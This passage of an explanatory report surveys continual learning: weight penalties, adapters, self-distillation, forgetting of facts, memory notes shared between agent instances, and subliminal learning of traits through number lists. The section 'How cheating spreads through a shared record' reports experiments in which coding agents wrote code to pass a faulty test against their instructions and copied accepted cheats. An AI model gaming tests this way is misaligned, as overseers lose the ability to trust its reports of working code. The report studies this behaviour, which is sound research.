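Another approach needs no old examples during the new training. Before the new task begins, a program estimates how much each weight matters for the old one, and training then penalises changes to the important weights. Chen, in *Never Stop Learning*, gives the formula for elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. Training minimises

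L_new(w) + (λ/2)[F₁(w₁ − w₁*)² + F₂(w₂ − w₂*)² + …].

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, w₁* is the first weight's value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F₁ measures that weight's importance to the old task. It is the squared slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged over the old data. If a small change in a weight would greatly alter the old answers, its F is large and the penalty keeps the weight close to its old value.

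In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally for the old task, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, training lowers w₁ only to 0.25. The network then outputs 0.75 on the old task instead of 1, and 0.25 on the new task instead of 0. With λ = 9, w₁ stops at 0.45. The output on the old task is then 0.95, but the network has learned hardly any of the new task.

No value of λ leads to the weights that solve both tasks. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it can't reflect that raising w₂ would make up for lowering w₁. Calculating these interactions for every pair of weights would solve the problem here, but a model with a billion weights has about half a billion billion pairs.

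Real networks can learn new tasks with less damage to old ones than this example suggests, because many of their weights matter little for any one task. Still, *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that penalty methods tend to fail in harder tests, where new categories arrive one after another and the model has to choose among all of them.

### Changing fewer weights

Engineers can also restrict which weights training may change. If they train only an adapter, they can restore the original model exactly by removing it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA adapters learn less than full fine-tuning but forget less. In the paper's own experiments, a small language model learned from users' feedback through an adapter, with replay of recent lessons. It still forgot when the lessons covered its skills unevenly. If most of the doctors' corrections concerned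 doses, for example, the hospital's model might get worse at explaining a diagnosis.

A separate adapter for every lesson would prevent overwriting, but the software would have to choose the right one for each request. An older design, the progressive network, adds a new column of weights for each task and freezes the previous ones. This eliminates forgetting, but the network keeps growing.

A memory layer contains a large table of entries, and each input uses only a few of them. Sparse memory finetuning changes only the entries that matter most for the new material. Teaching the model the pharmacy's opening hours would then leave most of the table unchanged, though two lessons that used the same entries could still conflict.

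Newer architectures build the trade-off into the whole network. Google's nested learning uses components that update at different speeds, so that fast ones can absorb new experience while slow ones keep what has proved useful over a longer time. French discusses a theory of the brain with a similar division, which suggests that people avoid catastrophic forgetting because the hippocampus and the neocortex do separate jobs in learning.

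### Staying close to what the model already does

The choice of training data can affect forgetting as much as the choice of which weights to train. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else wrote, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own answers. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They could predict how much a model had forgotten from how far its answers on the new task had moved from the base model's.

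Suppose the hospital's model already gives doses in milligrams in a third of its drafts. Reinforcement learning can make those drafts more common without changing much else. Fine-tuning on a senior consultant's letters teaches the model to use milligrams, but also pushes it towards the consultant's greetings and sentence length. These extra changes move weights that other skills depend on.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which the hospital may not have. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs no scores and is much like Dong and colleagues' training on Frozen Lake. The difference is that the teacher copy of the model has an expert's worked example in its context window instead of the model's own notes.

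On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with seven billion weights succeeded 42% of the time on its own and every time as the teacher, when it had a relevant example. The teacher's answers also stayed fairly close to the base model's, at a distance of 0.68 on the researchers' measure, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined soon after training on the next one began. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills while it learned the new ones. The model still lost some older abilities. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much computing and four times as long as supervised fine-tuning.

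Self-distillation also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its context window. On the science questions, a model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning. The seven-billion model scored four points higher with self-distillation, and a 14-billion model scored seven points higher. This is encouraging for larger models, but three skills are a short sequence compared with what an assistant would encounter in a year. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) also describes failures of related methods in models that reason at length before they answer.

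### Twenty facts, one at a time

A longer sequence produced much more forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with four billion weights 20 invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a new adapter for each fact and added it to the model's weights, without replaying any earlier fact.

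They compared several kinds of training. In the simplest, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats. In another, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Three versions of distillation used the same 24 prompts, but the model learned from a teacher that had the fact in its context window. The table shows how well the model answered new questions about the first 19 facts after it had learned the twentieth.

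| Training for each fact | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1 |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13 |
| On-policy distillation, two versions | 27 and 31 |
| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46 |

On-policy training again did better than training on the teacher's answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. But fine-tuning on varied examples did better still, which seems to contradict their results, possibly because a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, had written the answers for fine-tuning, while in distillation the small model had to guide itself. Another difference is that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on all their new facts together.

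O'Neill and colleagues next tested whether a well-taught fact lasts longer. They taught the model one fact, using either the repeated statement or the varied examples, and then taught it ten more. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference. When the later facts came as repeated statements, the model correctly answered 9.0% or 7.8% of questions about the first fact, depending on how it had learned that fact. When the later facts came as varied examples, it correctly answered 47.8% or 44.2%.

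This is a problem for anyone who wants to pool lessons in one model. A hospital could prepare its lesson carefully and still lose it because another hospital taught the next one badly. Whoever runs the shared training would have to set standards for every lesson.

The reason varied examples do so little damage is less clear. Repeating one sentence moved the weights further than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, so the benefit may come partly from smaller weight changes. The researchers also tried a penalty that makes each new adapter respond to different combinations of inputs than the earlier adapters do. It cut the overlap between adapters by more than half, but accuracy rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, which could be chance. The overlap was already tiny without the penalty, so something else must have caused most of the forgetting.

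The forgotten facts had not vanished completely. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, yet the original sentence typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. For example, it might answer a question about how to melt Zorvathine with details from a different invented fact.

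Researchers had seen hints of this in much older networks. French describes networks that appeared to have lost everything but relearned it very quickly, although later work found that some forgetting is more complete. If the knowledge is still partly there, a short refresher might restore it with less training than teaching it again would take. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether the forgotten facts could be recovered.

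### Why a fact is harder to teach than a skill

Skills usually have a pattern that runs through many examples. A thousand discharge letters all push the weights towards the same structure, and that structure also helps with the next letter. An isolated fact, such as that Zorvathine melts in the cold, lacks this support because nothing else the model has learned implies it, and the behaviour of ordinary metals suggests the opposite.

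French cites early work that supports this distinction. A network that had already trained on a random sample of a very regular subject could learn more of it without catastrophic interference. New examples resembled the old ones, so the weights hardly had to change. A large language model's base training might protect many of its skills in the same way, but it protects an arbitrary fact much less.

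Repeating a fact is also easier than using it. O'Neill and colleagues asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is far colder than −10 °C. After training on the repeated statement, the model often recited the melting rule without reaching the right conclusion. Its score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer that included the fact than when they required the right conclusion. After training on varied examples, the gap was only three or four points. Training for eight times as long on the repeated statement did not help the model use the fact.

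Shenfeld and colleagues found the same difficulty with real events. They tried to teach a model about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. "Direct" questions were about a particular disaster, such as which regions an earthquake affected. "Indirect" questions required the model to combine what it had learned, for example to list the countries that needed international aid.

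| Method | Direct questions, all details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Right article supplied in the context window | 91 | 100 |

Training on the articles alone barely helped, so a hospital couldn't expect its model to learn a new drug guideline by training once on the document. A person or another model would first have to turn the guideline into many questions and answers. Putting the right article in the context window worked slightly better than any of the training methods and didn't change the weights.

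### How much room the weights have

A model can't hold more information than its file does. A weight stored in 16 bits holds at most 16 bits of information, and each of K3's four-bit weights holds at most about four. The room for new facts is smaller, because a network uses much of that space for grammar and reasoning.

Even so, lack of space can't explain why O'Neill and colleagues' model forgot. Its four billion weights took up 16 bits each, or 64 billion bits in total. The sentence about Zorvathine has fewer than 60 characters, or fewer than 500 bits as plain text, so twenty such facts need fewer than 10,000 bits. Like the two-weight network, the model almost certainly had room for everything, but training didn't produce weights that kept it all.

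A network runs out of room for new facts sooner if engineers restrict how far its weights may move. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that confines new learning to a small range around the existing weights, so that the file the developer ships stays the same. After the model learned four batches of 500 facts in sequence, its recall of the first batch had fallen to 31% of its initial level.

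Each batch also used up a constant share of the remaining room, leaving the next one about 82.5% as much to work with. Adding up an endless series of such updates gives

1 + 0.825 + 0.825² + … = 1/(1 − 0.825) ≈ 5.7.

All future updates together could therefore use only about 5.7 times as much room as the first, and twelve updates would use 90% of that. Part of the forgetting came from later batches overwriting earlier ones, as happens in any network. The available room also shrank steadily, which was specific to learning within fixed limits.

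Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. Chen's survey, which an AI system wrote, cites evidence that larger models resist forgetting better. The answer may depend on what the comparison holds fixed, because a larger model has more room for new learning but also more existing ability to lose.

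### When a new fact changes something else

Learning a few facts can weaken a model's unrelated abilities. O'Neill and colleagues tested their model on 100 unrelated questions covering school mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions. Its score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after it learned the 20 facts from varied examples. Its accuracy on questions about the consequences of an unfamiliar fact given in the prompt also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%.

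All 20 facts were invented, and most contradicted something the model had already learned, which may have made the damage unusually large. A pharmacy's new closing time, for example, would contradict very little. Still, the result means that a developer has to check much more than whether an update taught the model what was intended.

The form of the training data can also cause side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical questions whose answers showed no working. Supervised fine-tuning shortened the model's responses from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300, and its accuracy on the medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. The model had apparently learned to reason less because its examples contained no reasoning. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%, with the minor side effect that the model sometimes began responses with phrases like "Based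 on the text" when there was no text.

*A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. The mechanism would be the same, since a tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on weights that other training can change.

Average scores can hide many of these changes. *ContinualDrive* (2026) studied updates to software that plans a car's movements. Updating the software to handle one kind of situation better changed the outcome in 26% to 29% of other scenarios. Yet the success rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because new successes offset most of the new failures. Suppose 27 outcomes change in 100 scenarios, 15 from success to failure and 12 from failure to success. The success rate falls by only three points, but the car now fails in 15 scenarios it used to handle. To find those failures,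 testers would need to compare each scenario's results before and after the update.

### Five years of new products at Bosch

Continual learning can be useful even when forgetting is only partly solved. Bosch uses sensor data to predict when its manufacturing machines will need maintenance. New product configurations keep entering production while the old ones continue, so the model has to learn each new one without getting worse on the others. The machines produce so much data that storing it all and retraining repeatedly is often impractical.

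Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning methods on 25 configurations that covered five years. The methods predicted better than the alternatives, including plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration, and reduced cost-related measures by more than 40%. This makes sense because plain fine-tuning overwrites earlier learning, and a separate model can't learn from the other products.

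The abstract doesn't name full retraining among the alternatives. The 40% figure therefore shows that continual learning is useful for a factory that can't keep its data, but not how close it comes to a model trained on all the data. Predicting maintenance is also a much narrower job than an office assistant's. The model predicts the same thing about a machine in every configuration, so what it learns from one product is likely to help with the next.

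### A question of cost or a missing ability

A company that keeps all its data can avoid forgetting by retraining from scratch on old and new material together, but cost limits how often it can do this. At DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million per run, retraining once a month would cost about $67 million a year. Daily retraining would cost $2 billion a year and use about 116,000 chips continuously. Replay makes updates cheaper, so a large company could probably release them more often than once a month.

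The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes roughly this view. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* summarises it as the belief that longer reinforcement learning, better context handling and more frequent new versions will eventually be indistinguishable from continual learning, without a fundamentally new way of learning.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks today's models can't learn on the job as people do, and that making them larger won't fix this. Sutton and Javed's objection to frozen weights is consistent with his view. According to the overview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The 2026 experiments on forgetting described here used small models, so they can't show what the leading companies have achieved internally.

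The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Retraining on everything prevents a model from forgetting, but it doesn't let the model learn from a single experience. O'Neill and colleagues needed 24 examples written by a stronger model to teach one fact well. A new doctor who is told once to write doses in milligrams can usually do so in the next letter.

Cursor's updates offer some support to each side. Cursor updated weights from user data every few hours, although *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* claims that nobody yet does this at scale. It used a known learning method and had no general solution to forgetting. But one user's correction barely affected an update. For a single correction to have a noticeable effect, a company would have to recognise that it was worth keeping, expand it into varied examples and test the new model for side effects.

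## Sharing notes and skill files while the weights stay fixed

Passing on a correction as a written note takes much less work than changing the weights. Engineers call the notes, records and skill files that a system keeps outside its weights "external memory". A bad note can't damage the weights, but it can mislead every instance that reads it until someone deletes it.

### How a note reaches another instance

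A short file of notes fits into every context window in full, but a longer one needs a retrieval system to pick out the notes that seem relevant. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), a test for coding agents, describes a typical one. After each task, the system stores a summary of the problem, the solution and whether it worked. An embedding model then turns the summary into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, the system converts its description in the same way, finds the closest summaries and puts them at the start of the agent's prompt, up to a token limit.

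A common measure of closeness between two lists, a and b, is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)/(|a||b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Suppose a request for a letter about tablets becomes (0.8, 0.6), the note about milligrams (0.6, 0.8) and a note about parking (−0.6, 0.8). The milligrams note scores 0.96 and the parking note scores 0, so the system retrieves the first. Real lists have hundreds of entries.

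This method can miss useful notes that don't resemble the request. For example, a request for a discharge letter may not turn up a note that the pharmacy closes at six, even though the patient has to collect tablets that evening.

### Records, lessons and skills

The simplest systems store records of past attempts, as SWE-Bench-CL does. These records keep the details, but the next agent has to work out which ones matter.

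Other systems store lessons. Google Research's *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a method that extracts strategies from successes and failures, and reports that it consistently improved performance and reduced redundant exploration. In a web browsing example, an early lesson was to look for page links. After more tasks, it became a rule to check the page's active filters, so that the agent wouldn't mistake one page of results for the complete list.

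*CLIN* (2023) tested an early system of this kind in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment with tasks such as growing a plant. On repeated attempts at the same task, CLIN scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also reflected on its attempts. Its lessons helped less elsewhere, raising its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.

A third kind of memory stores skills as instructions or code. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the video game Minecraft, saved working programs that its later programs could call. Anthropic's skills for its Claude models are folders of instructions, sometimes with code. The model first gets only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task requires them. Code has the advantage of running the same way every time, while a model may interpret a written lesson differently from one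 task to the next.

But a skill that helps with one kind of task can hurt on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on 12 rounds of code repair. When the stored skills were held fixed and only access to them changed, a useful skill could raise or lower overall performance depending on which tasks could retrieve it. The paper's method runs code to decide which new skills to keep and lets agents retrieve only skills from the same family of tasks. It improved performance in the experiments with Qwen models.

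### Whether the tasks have anything in common

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared memory systems on two kinds of task sequence. In the linked sequences, agents could reuse parts of their earlier work. For example, an agent might write a function that finds the next working day, then need it in a program that schedules appointments. The ordinary sequences didn't guarantee such links.

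The table shows average accuracy on coding problems, in per cent, as listed on Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*.

| Memory system | Linked tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe | 66.7 | 43.1 |
| ExpRAG | 62.5 | 39.6 |
| ReMem | 58.3 | 41.7 |
| DC-RS | 48.6 | 35.4 |
| LangMem | 44.4 | 39.6 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
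| AWM | 39.6 | 44.5 |

ExpRAG retrieves records of similar past tasks. Shu and colleagues' MemProbe stores records, lessons and skills, and filters out unreliable ones. Both helped a lot on linked tasks, but on ordinary tasks no memory system did better than having no memory at all. Three other systems didn't help even on linked tasks, so saving the right experience isn't enough if the system retrieves or presents it badly.

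The instances in one hospital department do related work, so each instance's notes should help the others. A store that pools notes from thousands of unrelated businesses would be more like the ordinary sequences, unless it kept each business's notes separate.

### Measuring what an agent learns on the job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks, each containing something an agent can learn only by doing the task. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shopping database. The columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries to answer later questions. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa explained that a string of competition maths problems would not work as a test because solving one doesn't necessarily help with the next.

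A strong model may score well without learning anything, so the benchmark also calculates a gain,

(m − f)/(r − f),

where m is the agent's average score with memory, f is its score when it starts every question fresh, and r is the highest possible score. On the database task, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without, and the maximum was 1. Its gain was therefore 0.346/0.795, or about 44% of the possible improvement.

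Five of the tested systems used the same model, GPT-5.4. The table shows their average gain over the six tasks and the cost of a full run.

| Memory | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which retrieves ten notes at a time | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Full history in the context window | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Codex, which shortens the history as it grows | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6 | 62.8 |
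| Notepad that the model edits | 7.8 | 14.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest gain of any system, at 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The comparison supports this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched the full history at the same price. The margins of error are also wide, at about nine points for the full history and six for Mem0.

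Snorkel AI's online leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, gives somewhat different figures, including a 15.6% gain for the notepad with GPT-5.4. In late November 2026 it still listed the same 12 systems and no model released after that spring. Current models may well make better use of their notes.

*SCLATE* (2026) found a more consistent benefit from notes. Across ten models and 346 rounds of work, every memory system did better than no memory. But agents often already have built-in notes, and adding a separate memory system to such agents lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

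### When old notes mislead

Halfway through the database task, Asawa and colleagues changed the database. For example, they added a column of updated electronics prices but left the old one in place. A query that uses the old column still runs, so the agent gets an outdated price and no error message. The researchers found that agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

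Written advice usually leaves out the observations behind it, which makes it harder to tell when the advice is out of date. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) points out that the advice can sound just as fluent and authoritative after conditions change. Recording the date and reason for each rule would at least help the next instance judge whether it still applies.

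Agents also made the opposite mistake of changing their minds too easily. In a sales forecasting task, one agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. Its overall score barely changed, from 0.945 to 0.936, but the agent let this one round of feedback outweigh everything it had seen before and decided that it had predicted too few. Its next forecast rose from 321 to 580 over five years.

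Another agent had the right information but didn't use it. It was estimating survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies that each measured different things. The fifteenth study left out things that the agent had seen measured in earlier studies. The agent decided that 28 of the groups didn't apply to the new data, gave them all the same estimate and scored close to zero.

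Notes can even make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Over 120 hands of poker against a computer opponent, Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) with a notepad and about 317 without memory. The opponent's style changed four times, so notes about one style may have misled the agent about the next. In sales forecasting, though, the same notepad produced the best score of any system.

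Something like catastrophic forgetting also happens when agents store what they learn as text. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tested ReasoningBank and two methods that rewrite an agent's instructions on four task sequences whose topics or procedures changed over time. The methods improved overall performance on most sequences, but those that adapted more quickly kept less of what they had learned. Rewriting a prompt shared by all tasks could overwrite an earlier lesson or interfere with a task the agent hadn't met yet. Hu (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, concludes that external memory turns continual learning into a problem of how to represent and retrieve experience, rather than solving it.

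### A million tokens a day

The agents in Continual Learning Bench had only their own history to manage. If 10,000 instances each wrote one 100-token lesson a day, together they would produce a million tokens daily. At K3's price of $3 per million tokens read, having all 10,000 instances read one day's lessons would cost $30,000. After a month, the lessons would total 30 million tokens, far more than fits in a million-token context window.

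The software therefore has to choose which lessons to give each instance. If each instance gets 2,000 tokens of notes, that is enough for 20 lessons. After a year, the software has to choose those 20 from 3.65 million, or about one in 180,000.

Choosing notes by similarity alone would often waste this space. If 500 doctors have corrected how their instances write doses, the 20 closest notes might all be versions of "use milligrams". A model could combine them into one, but *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that repeated rewriting can damage good notes. Summaries can also drop rare but important observations, such as the first report that the pharmacy now closes at five.

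Some lessons will also be wrong. If 1% are, the store gains 100 wrong ones every day. An instance that reads 20 lessons chosen at random has an 18% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). At 30 seconds per lesson, checking one day's new lessons would take 83 hours, so the hospital would need about ten full-time reviewers.

Software could instead compare how well instances do with and without each lesson. If a lesson raises the success rate from 80% to 85%, detecting this reliably takes roughly 900 tasks with the lesson and 900 without it. Even if every task tested 20 lessons at once, each instance would have to do 45 tasks a day just to test new lessons, and most lessons would be relevant to only a few of those tasks.

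### Sharing internal states instead of words

Instances can also exchange some of the numbers they compute while reading. For each token, a transformer computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it saves in a cache and reuses when it processes later tokens. Another instance with the same weights can load this cache and continue as if it had read the text itself.

A cache is much larger than the text it comes from. If a model stores 128 kilobytes per token, a 100-token note takes up 12.8 megabytes, compared with about 500 bytes as text. The cache gives a second instance of the same model no extra information, because that instance could calculate the same cache from the text. Sharing it mainly saves the time needed to read a long document again. The cache of a whole conversation passes on more than a short summary would, but so does the full transcript.

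A different model can't use the cache directly, because its weights are fitted to different keys and values. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a method that transforms one model's cache and fuses it with another's. Across a range of tasks and model pairs, this gave better results than exchanging text and was more efficient. The improvement is plausible because the first model doesn't have to compress what it has computed into a few sentences.

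The main drawback of sharing internal representations is compatibility. If each direction between two models needs its own translator, ten models need 90 translators, while all ten can read the same English note. *ExpWeaver* uses internal representations for long-term memory too, storing an agent's past experiences in them instead of in text. This avoids filling the context window, but a doctor, for example, can't read such a memory to check whether it recommends the wrong dose.

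### How cheating spreads through a shared record

A shared record can spread bad habits as well as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' code. An automatic check had usually labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

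Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two small open-weight models were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

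One explanation is that agents treat the label as permission. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Permission alone was sometimes enough to start the cheating. In the first round, before agents had any teammate's code to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

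Agents can also learn a working way to cheat from the record. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. The problem is hard to fix because useful notes also help by showing an agent how to do something it might not have thought of.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

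Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The experiments didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

The cheating habit carried over much less through written notes than through a continuing conversation. Agents whose first problem came with a record of an accepted cheat, and agents whose first record was empty, went on to a second problem with an empty record. When the conversation continued, 70% of those who had seen the cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had not.

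The results show that testing one instance alone can miss what a team of instances will do. They don't measure how often agents would cheat in ordinary work. Cheating was unusually tempting here because an honest agent could never pass every test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Notes or practice

Part of the case for relying on notes is that decades of research on updating weights have produced little, according to Letta, a company that builds software for agents with memory. Letta counts Cursor's Tab model as the one notable exception, but says its updates improve one model for everyone and don't let an individual agent learn from its own experience. Letta has a commercial interest in this view, but Cursor's data supports the point about individual learning, since one user's correction barely affected an update.

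Longer context windows strengthen the case, because an agent can keep more of its history and summarise less, but reading that history costs money. At K3's rates, 2,000 tokens of notes add 0.6 cents to the cost of each letter and 500,000 tokens of history add $1.50, whereas a habit trained into the weights adds nothing.

Notes also work better between instances of one model than between people. The physicists who read about the TEA laser lacked the tacit knowledge of those who had built it. Two instances of the same model have the same weights, so the reader already has every skill the writer started with, and the note only has to supply what the writer has learned since.

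This doesn't help when the new thing is hard to put into words. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that notes provide only the fast half of learning, and that agents also need a slower process that turns experience into lasting knowledge. The experiment by Fallah and colleagues supports this view, since training on past conversations worked far better than putting examples in the context window. For facts, Shenfeld and colleagues' test on recent disasters is evidence against it.

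*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on one model with eight billion weights and found problems with both prompt rewriting and self-distillation, according to the review site arxiviq. A method that rewrites the prompt adapted quickly, but the model's score on finance questions fell by nearly 40% when the subject changed to biology. Self-distillation kept or improved the model's original level in every subject, but it had trouble replacing facts that had changed. It also damaged unrelated knowledge, and the score for facts that hadn't changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

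The hospital would do better to keep the pharmacy's hours in a note, which someone can correct the same day. Training makes more sense for a skill like judging how much detail a worried patient needs, which doctors can show in a thousand letters but can't reduce to a rule. The software could also start with a note and later train the lesson into the weights, as Dong and colleagues did with their game-playing models. But *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* points out that it is still an open question how to check whether a model trained this way has learned a general skill or only memorised the examples.

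## Moving a learned skill to a different or newer model

Training a skill into a model's weights ties the skill to that model. If the hospital switches to a newer model, it can paste its note about the pharmacy into the new model's context window the same day, but its adapter for writing discharge letters will usually stop working. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) notes that when a developer replaces a base model, users have to retrain their adapters or throw them away.

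Sometimes the adapter has the wrong shape. An adapter made for a table of weights with 8,000 columns won't fit a table with 6,000. But an adapter can also fail on a model of the same shape.

### Two units in a different order

Each layer of a network consists of hidden units, each of which computes one number from the previous layer's output and passes it on. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary.

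For example, two networks, A and B, might each have one input and the same two hidden units. One unit responds to positive inputs, so it outputs 2 when the input is 2 and 0 when the input is −2. The other responds to negative inputs, so it outputs 0 when the input is 2 and 2 when the input is −2. Network A lists the positive unit first, multiplies its output by 3 and the other unit's by 1, and adds the results. Network B lists the units in the opposite order but keeps each unit's weight the same, so it gives the same answer as A for every input.

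Suppose fine-tuning raises A's first weight by 2, which strengthens its response to positive inputs. The table shows the effect of adding the same change to B.

| Network | First weight | Second weight | Output for 2 | Output for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| A after fine-tuning | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| B with A's change | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| B with A's change reordered | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

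Without reordering, the change strengthens B's response to negative inputs instead. An engineer could easily find the right order here, but a layer with 1,000 units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. Networks that start from different random weights may also learn different features, and then no order would match them perfectly. Models fine-tuned from one base model avoid the problem because their units start in the same places and change only a little.

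### A love of cats passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an example of this dependence in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers and used 10,000 of the teacher's 30,000 answers as training data. They trained a "student" with the same base model on these numbers, and a control student on numbers from a model without that instruction.

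When the researchers asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The method also worked for some politicians. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier did barely better than guessing at telling a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones.

Skills can also pass between models this way. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of random words, raising its accuracy from 10% to 93%. They then trained student models on the teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary requests, none of which involved counting letters. The students became better at counting letters than control students did.

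Cloud and colleagues concluded that number lists pass on a preference only if the teacher and student share a base model. Feng and colleagues tested this with a million lists from a cat-loving version of Qwen, an open-weight model. Students based on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of their answers. Students based on Llama, a different model, named it in only a few per cent of theirs, but before training a Llama model had not named it once in 1,000 answers.

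### Why a shared start matters

A model with two weights, both at 0, shows how this can happen. Suppose the numbers it outputs depend on w₁ + w₂ and its fondness for cats depends on w₁ alone. Training the teacher to love cats raises w₁ to 0.4, which also changes its numbers. The student could match those numbers by raising either weight, and training raises both equally, to 0.2 each. The student now produces the same numbers as the teacher and has half its fondness for cats.

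In a different model, fondness for cats might depend on a third weight that doesn't affect the numbers. Learning the numbers then wouldn't change the model's fondness for cats.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result. Suppose the teacher's weights have moved a small distance Δ from the shared start. Its outputs change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

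ηJᵀJΔ,

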